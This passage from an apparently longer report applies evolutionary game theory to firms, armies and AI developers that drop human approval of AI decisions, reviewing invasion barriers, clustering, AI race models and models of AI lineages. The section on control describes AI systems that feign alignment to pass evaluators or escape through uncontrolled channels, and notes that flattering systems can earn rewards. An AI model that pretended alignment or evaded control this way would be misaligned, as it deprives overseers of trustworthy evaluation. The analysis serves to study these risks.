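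With a thousand firms, about 250 have to automate at a loss before automation starts to pay, and an invasion almost never gets that far by chance. The one-third rule does not show this because it assumes that selection is weak compared with the size of the population. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that one has to make selection weak first and then let the population grow large, not the reverse. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a barrier of 2/9 where selection favours the invader only in populations of 10 to 76. Under strong selection, according to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), the test for a finite population becomes the ordinary ESS test.

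Within its limits, the rule is quite general. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Lessard and Ladret with showing that it holds for a very large class of models in population genetics. *Fixation probabilities and hitting times under low levels of frequency-dependent selection* (2018) extends it to a group of automators that start together, raising the threshold from one third to (1 + x)/3 for a starting share x. If a tenth of all firms automate at once, for example, selection favours them at any barrier below about 37%. But *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) finds that the rule can break down in a growing population, where selection may help an invader even if the barrier is above one third. A young industry that new firms are still entering may therefore be less safe than its barrier suggests.

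In the stag hunt, an expected penalty F on every automator makes the barrier (1 + F)/4. A modest penalty of just over 0.33 raises the barrier above one third, and a penalty of 1 raises it to one half. Restraint is already stable without the penalty, but in a small industry the penalty lowers the risk that a few chance events will end restraint.

In the smallest populations, restraint also loses its advantage in payoffs, because a strategy spreads by doing better than its neighbours. If one of two firms automates, it gets 3 and its rival gets −1. The automator gets 1 point less than under mutual restraint but 4 points more than its rival, so an investor who compares the two will prefer it. In this stag hunt, a lone automator is ahead in any population of five or fewer. Taylor and colleagues call a strategy that gains in this way "spiteful", since it succeeds partly by lowering the payoffs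 of others.

The harm h that automation does to rivals cancelled out of each actor's own calculation earlier, but it still counts when investors, voters or generals compare rivals. Two great powers that judge their military policies by who is ahead could therefore abandon restraint in a stag hunt, even though both would be better off in absolute terms if they both kept it.

### Dealing with one's own kind

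So far, we have assumed that players meet at random. If restrainers deal mostly with each other, they keep more of the benefits of restraint, and automators have fewer restrained partners to exploit. Bergstrom, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, measures this clustering with an index of assortativity, r, which is the chance that a restrainer meets another restrainer minus the chance that an automator meets a restrainer. At r = 0 meetings are random, and at r = 1 everyone meets only their own kind.

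When automators are rare, a restrainer gets almost exactly R. An automator meets its own kind with probability r and a restrainer otherwise, so it gets rP + (1 − r)T. Restraint withstands rare automators when

r > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, this is 2/4, or 0.5. The same fraction was the minimum weight on the future in repeated play. Retaliation and clustering work the same way here, since under both an automator sometimes gets P when it would otherwise get T.

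| Clustering (r) | What happens in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | Automators spread from any share |
| 0.52 | Automators spread if they start above 17% |
| 0.55 | Automators spread if they start above 44% |
| 0.60 or more | Restraint spreads from any share |

A small increase in clustering can turn a population where automation always wins into one where it always loses. Protecting restraint takes less clustering than restoring it. At r = 0.55, an industry that has never automated can withstand a large minority of automators, but in a fully automated industry, a few firms that bring back human approval will fail.

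Suppose companies that buy services from each other set up a label for suppliers that have humans approve their consequential decisions. Restrainers do 80% of their business only with labelled firms and the rest with anyone. If no automator can get the label, r is 0.8. If each automator has probability m of getting it by deceiving inspectors, r falls to 0.8(1 − m), and the label protects restraint as long as m is below 37.5%. The true limit may be higher, because an unlabelled firm in an industry full of labelled ones might find no partner for most of its business.

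The scheme depends on restrainers refusing offers from automators. Every firm in a prisoner's dilemma does better with a restrained partner than with an automator: a restrainer gets 4 instead of −1, and an automator gets 6 instead of 2. Automators will therefore try to attract labelled partners too, perhaps by offering lower prices. Leimar and McNamara warn that the freedom to change partners can help cheats, who exploit one partner after another before others find out. A public register of firms that have lost the label would make this harder.

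Armies can use clustering only with their allies. An alliance could share targeting data only with members whose officers approve each strike, but no member can choose its adversaries by the same rule.

### Conditional restraint in a population

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) applied evolutionary stability to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They drew on two computer tournaments in which strategies submitted by researchers played many rounds against each other. Tit for tat, called conditional restraint in this report, won both. Axelrod and Hamilton argued that it can also withstand constant defectors if the same players are likely enough to meet again.

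In the earlier repeated game with δ = 0.9, restraint was worthwhile for an actor at least 16% confident that its rival was also a retaliator. The same payoffs apply to conditional restraint, so its invasion barrier is 84%. Repetition therefore raises the number of automators needed to end restraint from one to more than 84% of the population.

Selection can also favour the spread of conditional restraint from a single firm, because it needs only 16% of the population to gain ground and so passes the one-third test. Nowak and colleagues developed this test to show that such spread is possible. With the payoffs used here, it requires an average of more than five rounds per pairing in a large population and more than 6.3 in a population of ten. Clustering also helps, since a small group of conditional restrainers in an automated industry does better than the automators if at least about 13%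 of its members' dealings are with each other.

Tournament victories and a high barrier do not make conditional restraint an ESS, although people, including Hila, often describe it as one. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that when the future matters enough, no strategy that always responds to the same history in the same way can be an ESS.

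Conditional restraint fails the second condition. In a population where everyone restrains, an unconditional restrainer, which never retaliates, behaves just like a conditional one. Each gets 40 in total against either type, so nothing stops unconditional restrainers from becoming common by chance. A constant automator gets 60 against an unconditional restrainer but only 24 against a conditional one. Once more than 44% of the population restrains unconditionally, automators average more than 40 and start to spread. As the unconditional restrainers disappear, the conditional ones can recover, but only if they make up more than about a sixth of those left.

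Unconditional restraint may spread even without chance, because retaliation requires firms to watch their rivals, which costs money. In an industry where nobody has automated for years, a firm that closes its monitoring department saves money and loses nothing. Unconditional restraint then has a small advantage and spreads faster than it would by chance. A treaty organisation that cuts its inspections after a decade without violations creates the same weakness.

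A more tolerant strategy can also displace conditional restraint. Suppose a few firms are suspicious and automate in the first round, then copy their rival. A conditional restrainer that meets one ends up in the alternating retaliation described earlier and gets about 23 in total. A firm that retaliates only after two breaches in a row ignores the first breach, restores mutual restraint and gets 35. But once such tolerant firms are common, a rival can automate every other round without provoking them and average 5 per round instead of 4.

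García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this kind of takeover an indirect invasion, because a harmless newcomer opens the way for a harmful one. They show that every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma is open to such invasions if the game is likely enough to continue. In their simulations, strategies could be of any complexity, and populations of 512 and 1,024 players still moved back and forth between cooperation and defection, so more sophisticated players would not end the cycle.

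Full automation does not last forever in these simulations either. Suspicious players, which defect first and then copy, can drift into a population of constant defectors because both always defect there. Once suspicious players are common enough, a strategy that cooperates twice before copying can invade. An industry might abandon human approval and later restore it, although harm from the automated years could be permanent.

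*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a later paper by Boyd, shows that if players always have some chance of error, a pure strategy can be an ESS, provided that it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Errors cause breaches even among restrainers, and strategies that had looked identical then do better or worse depending on how they respond. An army that runs exercises with simulated violations might get a similar benefit, since the exercises would reveal which units no longer react to a breach.

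Whether a strategy remains stable when players make mistakes depends on the payoffs and on timing. Leimar and McNamara mention "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. It fails with the payoffs used here, because a constant automator alternates between 6 and 2 against it and collects about 41, slightly more than the 40 from mutual restraint. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that the strategy can be stable when players move at the same time, errors are rare and cooperation is valuable enough, but that no cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round is an ESS when players take turns. Firms and armies usually respond to what a rival has already done, which is closer to taking turns.

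### One powerful automator

An ESS withstands a small share of ordinary newcomers. A single automator is a small share of the population by number, but its effects may be large.

Suppose an industry has 100 insurers and one of them writes 30% of all policies. If the others face it in 30% of their contests for customers, its automating has the same effect on them as 30% of all firms automating, which is above the barrier of one quarter. They then get 2.5 from restraint and 2.7 from automation. The large insurer would lose by automating first, since it would get 3 instead of 4 against restrained rivals, but a misjudgement by its board could push the industry into automation.

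A shared supplier can have the same effect even if it isn't a competitor. Anthropic's new default in its coding tool, for example, could move many users to automation at once without each of them deciding to. The theory assumes that newcomers are rare and independent, and both assumptions may fail when a default changes.

Some automators might also take over their rivals' positions directly. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* studies newcomers whose copies always displace a rival, whereas an ordinary newcomer's copies may displace one of its own kind. These "replacers" tend to spread whatever their share of the population, even if their payoffs are no higher than anyone else's. By the paper's formula, one replacer in a population of 100 takes over with a probability of 7.6%, compared with 1% for an ordinary newcomer. In the stag hunt with 100 firms, where automating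 alone pays less than restraint, the ability to displace rivals would raise a lone automator's chance of taking over from 1% to about 5%. The model comes from population biology and concerns gradual replacement, so it probably understates what an actor that took a whole market at once could do.

Part of this objection concerns the payoffs. If a state that automates alone has some chance of winning a war outright, T has to include the expected value of that victory as well as the gains from ordinary competition. In the stag hunt with T = 3 and R = 4, if victory is worth 50, a chance of victory above about 2% raises T above R, and restraint fails the first condition.

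The rest of the objection holds even if automating alone is a mistake. In a large population, a firm that automates at a loss shrinks or returns to human approval, while its restrained rivals survive and others copy them. This correction works only if the rivals survive. Leimar and McNamara point out that animals fight to the death when a single contest decides nearly everything, as when two honeybee queens emerge in a colony that only one can inherit. Similarly, a state that disarmed all its rivals would not face this correction, even if it later regretted removing its officers from the loop.

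## Population models of human oversight under competition

Applying the conditions for evolutionary stability requires knowing the payoffs, but nobody has measured what a whole industry gains or loses by removing human approval. Researchers have instead written stories about automated companies and built models of AI developers, AI users and competing AI systems.

### Automated firms that trade with each other

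Critch and Russell (2023) tell a fictional story called "The Production Web" in *TASRA*. Companies adopt software that assists managers, who find they can automate their own jobs almost entirely. Firms close to full automation negotiate and deliver faster, and firms that insist on human workers cannot match their prices. Eventually almost all companies either fail or automate. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade so much with each other that they need nothing from anyone else. By the time people realise that this web is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too heavily to stop it.

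The argument assumes that automation makes a firm cheaper or faster, and that automated firms prefer automated partners because neither side has to wait for a person. It also assumes that people cannot agree on when to slow down, and that a self-sufficient web of companies has no commercial reason to protect anyone.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, extend the argument to armed forces and add that people gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control.

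Part of the cost advantage in Critch and Russell's story comes from replacing workers, which a firm can do while a human still approves its consequential decisions. The argument against human approval is mainly about speed, so it depends on the premise about trading partners.

If automating is profitable even when all of a firm's partners are human-run, one automator is enough to start the spread, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Preferential trade among automated firms then only speeds up the spread, but it can decide the outcome when the first automators are at a disadvantage. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to each of two human-run firms and 6 to each of two automated ones. In a mixed deal each side gets 3, because the automated firm still has to wait and the human-run firm suffers from its partner's errors. With random partners, the invasion barrier is 25%. If automated firms seek each other out,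 even a few can do better than the human-run firms, provided the index of assortativity (the measure of clustering used earlier) is above one third. A rare automator then makes more than a third of its deals with other automators.

In the previous section, clustering protected restraint because two restrainers did better together than two automators. Here two automators do better together, so clustering works against restraint. Yet if full automation also did damage worth 3 to every firm, each would be worse off, with 3 instead of 4, and no firm could avoid this loss by keeping its own approvers. The growth of a few automators into a majority depends on the premise that two automated firms gain more from a deal than two human-run firms do. Critch and Russell offer no data on this.

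*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story and adds an attempt to restore oversight. Executives who reintroduce it face a shareholder revolt, and governments require human oversight of major decisions only after automated companies control most manufacturing. With a barrier of 25%, a temporary law would have to return more than three quarters of a fully automated economy to human approval for the change to last after the law expired.

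Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition weakens safety measures and that natural selection among the AI systems themselves then favours selfish ones, which are more likely to take control from people. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), drawing partly on Boudry and Friederich (2025), rejects the comparison with organisms. It argues that organisms evolved to promote their own survival, whereas people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering.

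This is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument for today's commercial AI. It is much weaker against Critch and Russell's, because even a perfectly obedient system will act without approval if its owner tells it to. Another objection is that firms ultimately depend on human customers. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, and accept that people use it to influence companies, for example through boycotts. But most people get their spending money from work, so the same automation that makes boycotts necessary could also weaken them.

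### The idealised AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study a race to develop AI. Developers in a population of 100 race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. They can always follow safety precautions, always ignore them, or follow them conditionally. Unsafe developers are faster and save the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their earnings. They also lose that round's income if someone discovers what they are doing.

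Han and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how close the prize is. If a developer can win it soon, the income earned along the way hardly matters. Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and q its risk of disaster. If the payoff for two safe developers is set at 1, the others are approximately

S = 0, T = 2s(1 − q), P = s(1 − q).

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when q > 1 − 1/s. Safe conduct becomes the more common outcome only when it is risk-dominant, which requires q > 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring precautions makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because unsafe conduct spreads there even though developers would earn more if they were all safe.

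The payoffs show that this zone contains two different games.

| Risk of disaster | T | P | Game | Share of unsafe developers that safety can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Deadlock | None |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | Stag hunt, unsafe conduct risk-dominant | 18% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | Stag hunt, safety risk-dominant | 82% |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk rises to 67%. Between 67% and 78%, a population that is already safe would resist a few unsafe newcomers, but chance would eventually make unsafe developers common enough to spread. A regulator in that range mainly has to keep unsafe developers rare, but has to change the payoffs if the risk is below 67%.

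Conditional safety does not move these thresholds, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival after the first round is already behind, and the rival takes the prize. With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety prevails disappears, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the rest.

When the prize is very far away, income from each round matters more, and safe and conditionally safe developers usually prevail. At low risk, their caution may reduce their own payoffs, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should then encourage risk-taking. But Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so an AI system that earned its developer money while harming the public would count as a success.

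The model is about unsafe development, but its precautions can be read as a requirement that a person approve each step. The weakest assumption for that purpose is that the faster side takes the whole prize, however small its lead, whereas an insurer whose managers delay claims by a day doesn't lose its whole market. Under this assumption, the dilemma zone would still run from 9% to 70% if dropping approval made a developer only 10% faster.

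Later models examine how regulation affects such races. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by two of the 2019 model's creators, finds that these models still largely assume winner-take-all competition. The models also leave out users, whose trust may decide which systems succeed. In the race experiment described earlier, people responded to risk much less than simulated imitators do.

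### Why selection might favour helpful AI

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat AI systems themselves as the competing population. Copies of a system that share the same behaviour form a lineage, and lineages that finance more copies become more common. A copy can spend all its resources on further copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or give up a share c of its resources to help people, which they call aligned behaviour. They ask what share of a lineage's activity will be aligned under selection.

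A lineage that helps people grows more slowly, and a larger or richer human population benefits its competitors just as much. Selection therefore favours self-directed AI unless helpful AI gets something the rest do not, which in the model is help after a failure. With probability p in each generation, a fault in shared software or hardware hits every copy at once. People then restore aligned copies with probability a and self-directed ones with probability 1 − a, so a measures how accurately they tell the two apart. Let k be the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it.

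A lineage of self-directed copies grows fastest in normal times, but without its own means of recovery, perfectly accurate people would leave all of it to die at the first failure. A fully aligned lineage survives but grows slowly. Since growth compounds, a mixture does best in the long run, much as an investor does better by insuring against ruin. If people offer nothing except restoration, the best aligned share is

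p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + k)/(2a − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The formula requires a to be above 50%. At exactly 50%, people restore both kinds equally often, and selection favours no alignment at all.

The table takes a 5% chance of failure per generation and a 10% cost of helping.

| Accuracy (a) | AI's own recovery relative to human help (k) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
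| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0% |

Alignment disappears once people's accuracy falls to 74%, even if the AI depends entirely on them. It also disappears, however accurate people are, once the AI can do for itself 53% of what they can do for it. Two developments raise this share, k. An AI lineage may invest in its own recovery, and it drops alignment altogether as soon as this protects it better than helping people does. AI may also become so common that people have to spread the same amount of help over many more copies.

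Some alignment may also not be enough for the human population to last. If self-directed activity harms people as much as aligned activity benefits them, and AI's influence keeps growing, more than half of all activity has to be aligned. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming AI could not restore itself, and the aligned share was high enough in 2.4% of them. They warn against reading the 2.4% as a probability, since nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate p.

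Regular rewards help much more than restoration. When people also gave favoured copies a bonus worth 20% of their normal resources, the figure rose to 36%. A bonus of at least c/(2a − 1) makes full alignment the best strategy even if failures are rare. With a cost c of 10% and an accuracy a of 90%, that is 12.5%. Customers who pay more for useful AI provide something like this bonus, so the objection that people select AI for usefulness is a serious one. However, a system that flatters its customers can also earn the bonus, which lowers accuracy.

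### Who does the checking

Lo and Zhao first assume that people check AI behaviour. But checking takes time and money, and people who don't check also benefit from better AI. Lo and Zhao therefore let the human population consist of checkers, who bear this cost, and others, who help AI systems at random. The checkers review what AI systems have done rather than approving actions beforehand, but both kinds of oversight have the same problem if careful people bear the cost and everyone shares the benefit.

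If everyone shares the benefit equally, checking dies out however many people check at first, because those who skip it always do better. This is a prisoner's dilemma as long as each person would rather check and have aligned AI than do neither. The result changes if checkers receive an extra benefit, for example because they know which systems to rely on. They receive it only if AI is at least partly aligned, which requires enough checkers.

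The next table uses the same figures as before and assumes that checkers never make mistakes and AI cannot restore itself. The first column gives the extra benefit that fully aligned AI would bring to a checker, as a multiple of the cost of checking.

| Extra benefit to checkers | Checkers needed for checking to spread | Non-checkers that checking can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 times the cost | No share is enough | None |
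| 4 times | 66% | 34% |
| 10 times | 54% | 46% |
| Extremely large | 49% | 51% |

Checking spreads to everyone if its share starts above the critical value and disappears if it starts below. The population therefore has two stable states, as in a stag hunt, and the last column is the invasion barrier. In a two-player stag hunt, each additional restrainer makes restraint a little more attractive. The main difference here is that extra checkers achieve nothing until they make up 49% of the population, because until then overall accuracy is too low for selection to favour any alignment. A campaign that raised their share from 10% to 40% would appear to have failed, and without further support its gains would fade.

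AI's growing influence can lower the critical share, the fraction of people who must be checking AI for checking to spread, because aligned AI matters more to people when there is more of it. Lo and Zhao show that checking can then decline at first and still take over later, provided AI becomes influential before too many people have stopped checking.

The weakest part of the model is its treatment of time. Checking spreads because checkers have more descendants, which takes generations of 25 to 30 years, whereas firms and users can copy a habit within months. Lo and Zhao also usually assume that AI adjusts at once to the behaviour that selection favours, but in their simulations of lineages after people lift restrictions on AI, the typical adjustment took between 12 and 45 human generations. The thresholds may well describe where such a population is heading, but not what people alive today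 should expect.

Hila does not model reproduction. Besides the earlier prisoner's dilemma over verification, Hila describes a second game in which members of a small group decide whether to disclose their use of AI and document their sources. This is a stag hunt, because each member does best by matching the others and everyone prefers high standards to low ones. A team can agree on high standards by talking, but a society that has stopped verifying probably needs audits and penalties.

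Hila also gives a formula for what a person gains by delegating when n people do so:

U(n) = Q(n)/C + bn.

Q is the quality of the result, C the effort it takes, and b the advantage of working the same way as others. Beyond some point, Q falls as undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to judge what they read. The formula covers only people who delegate, but the game also depends on what happens to those who still verify. If the errors harm them just as much, the errors give nobody a reason to verify, and the result can be a prisoner's dilemma. If verification protects them, it becomes more valuable as delegation spreads, and a mix of delegators and verifiers can persist, as in the game of chicken. If the advantage of conforming is large, there are two stable states, as in a stag hunt.

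Hila estimates none of these quantities, so the claim that verification is a prisoner's dilemma is an assumption. The assumption seems least likely to hold where verification protects the person who does it. For example, a lawyer who checks AI-written citations avoids embarrassment in court even if every other lawyer has stopped checking. The assumption seems more plausible for a citizen who reports a dangerous AI system, because that person gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

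### Control and what follows it

People can also favour helpful AI before a failure occurs by deciding which systems run, which is closer to human approval. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty that reduces the growth of any system an evaluator judges to be self-directed. A lineage of systems can then comply, accept the penalty, or spend resources either on looking aligned when it is not or on spreading through channels that nobody controls.

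In their example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, looking aligned by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Self-directed behaviour does best when the penalty is below about 12%, compliance does best between 12% and 56%, and merely looking aligned does best above that. Honest systems are occasionally penalised by mistake, while systems that invest in appearances always pass, so once the penalty is severe enough, honest systems grow more slowly than those that pretend.

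This qualifies the earlier finding that a higher penalty can make up for poor detection. If evaluators misjudge 20% of systems, the workable range shrinks to between 16% and 28%. At 30%, no penalty makes compliance the best strategy, so the only remedies are to improve evaluation or make pretence more expensive.

Control may also weaken because people lose the ability to exercise it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that the penalty people can impose depends on how many can still manage without AI. Keeping that ability reduces growth by 30% in normal times and helps only when AI fails. If AI has a 6% chance of failing in a human generation, selection preserves the ability in only a fifth of the population. The maximum penalty then falls from 50% to 10%, which is too small to make compliance worthwhile in the example above. More reliable AI makes this worse, much as it made human reviewers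 more expensive to motivate in the insurance example.

Even when control works, its effects may not last after it ends. Suppose control has produced a fully aligned lineage, and people then stop controlling AI and restore helpful and self-directed systems equally often. If helping shrinks the aligned lineage by 5% relative to a self-directed competitor in each AI generation, and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the lineage's relative size falls by about 92% in one human generation (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). If people already reward helpful systems when control ends, the population instead settles at whatever aligned share those rewards support. This gives regulators a reason to have liability rules or customer rewards in place before relaxing a requirement for human approval.

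Lo and Zhao find that AI cannot drive the human population to zero if it needs people to recover from failures, because fewer people means less help and therefore less AI. Once AI can recover and grow on its own, that protection is gone, and the outcome may depend on chance. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, the aligned share rose high enough within ten generations for lasting human growth.

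### Delegates with fixed instructions

In all these models, less human involvement is a danger, but Han, Leibo and colleagues review several experiments in which people became more cooperative when they handed their decisions to a simple program. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a game in which a group must contribute enough to reach a target or risk losing its money. Groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed an agent to play for them than when they played themselves.

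Han, Leibo and colleagues attribute this to commitment. A person who sees others contribute too little may stop contributing out of anger, while a program carries on. Terrucha and colleagues (2025) later let participants revise their programs, and these participants still reacted less to a bad first round than people who played directly. If two armies tend to answer every apparent breach with one of their own, a program that ignores the first breach might keep the peace better than an angry officer.

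These programs are fully automated by the definition used here, since nobody approves each move. But a person has decided in advance what they may do, and the games are short and have known rules, whereas an army can't list every situation its drones will meet. The gains in the group experiment were also unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves.

Other experiments in the review are less encouraging. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that delegation made people more dishonest, especially when they didn't have to ask for the dishonesty explicitly. March (2021) surveyed more than 160 experiments with computer players and found that people act more selfishly towards these players and may learn to exploit them. Similarly, in a population model by Terrucha and colleagues (2024), the players that can adapt become less cooperative when artificial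 players are cooperative enough.

Programs with fixed instructions may sustain cooperation among people who all use them, but people who don't use them may exploit those who do. For example, a firm that lets software negotiate without human approval, and strictly instructs it to be fair, could lose business to a rival that has learned how much the software will concede.
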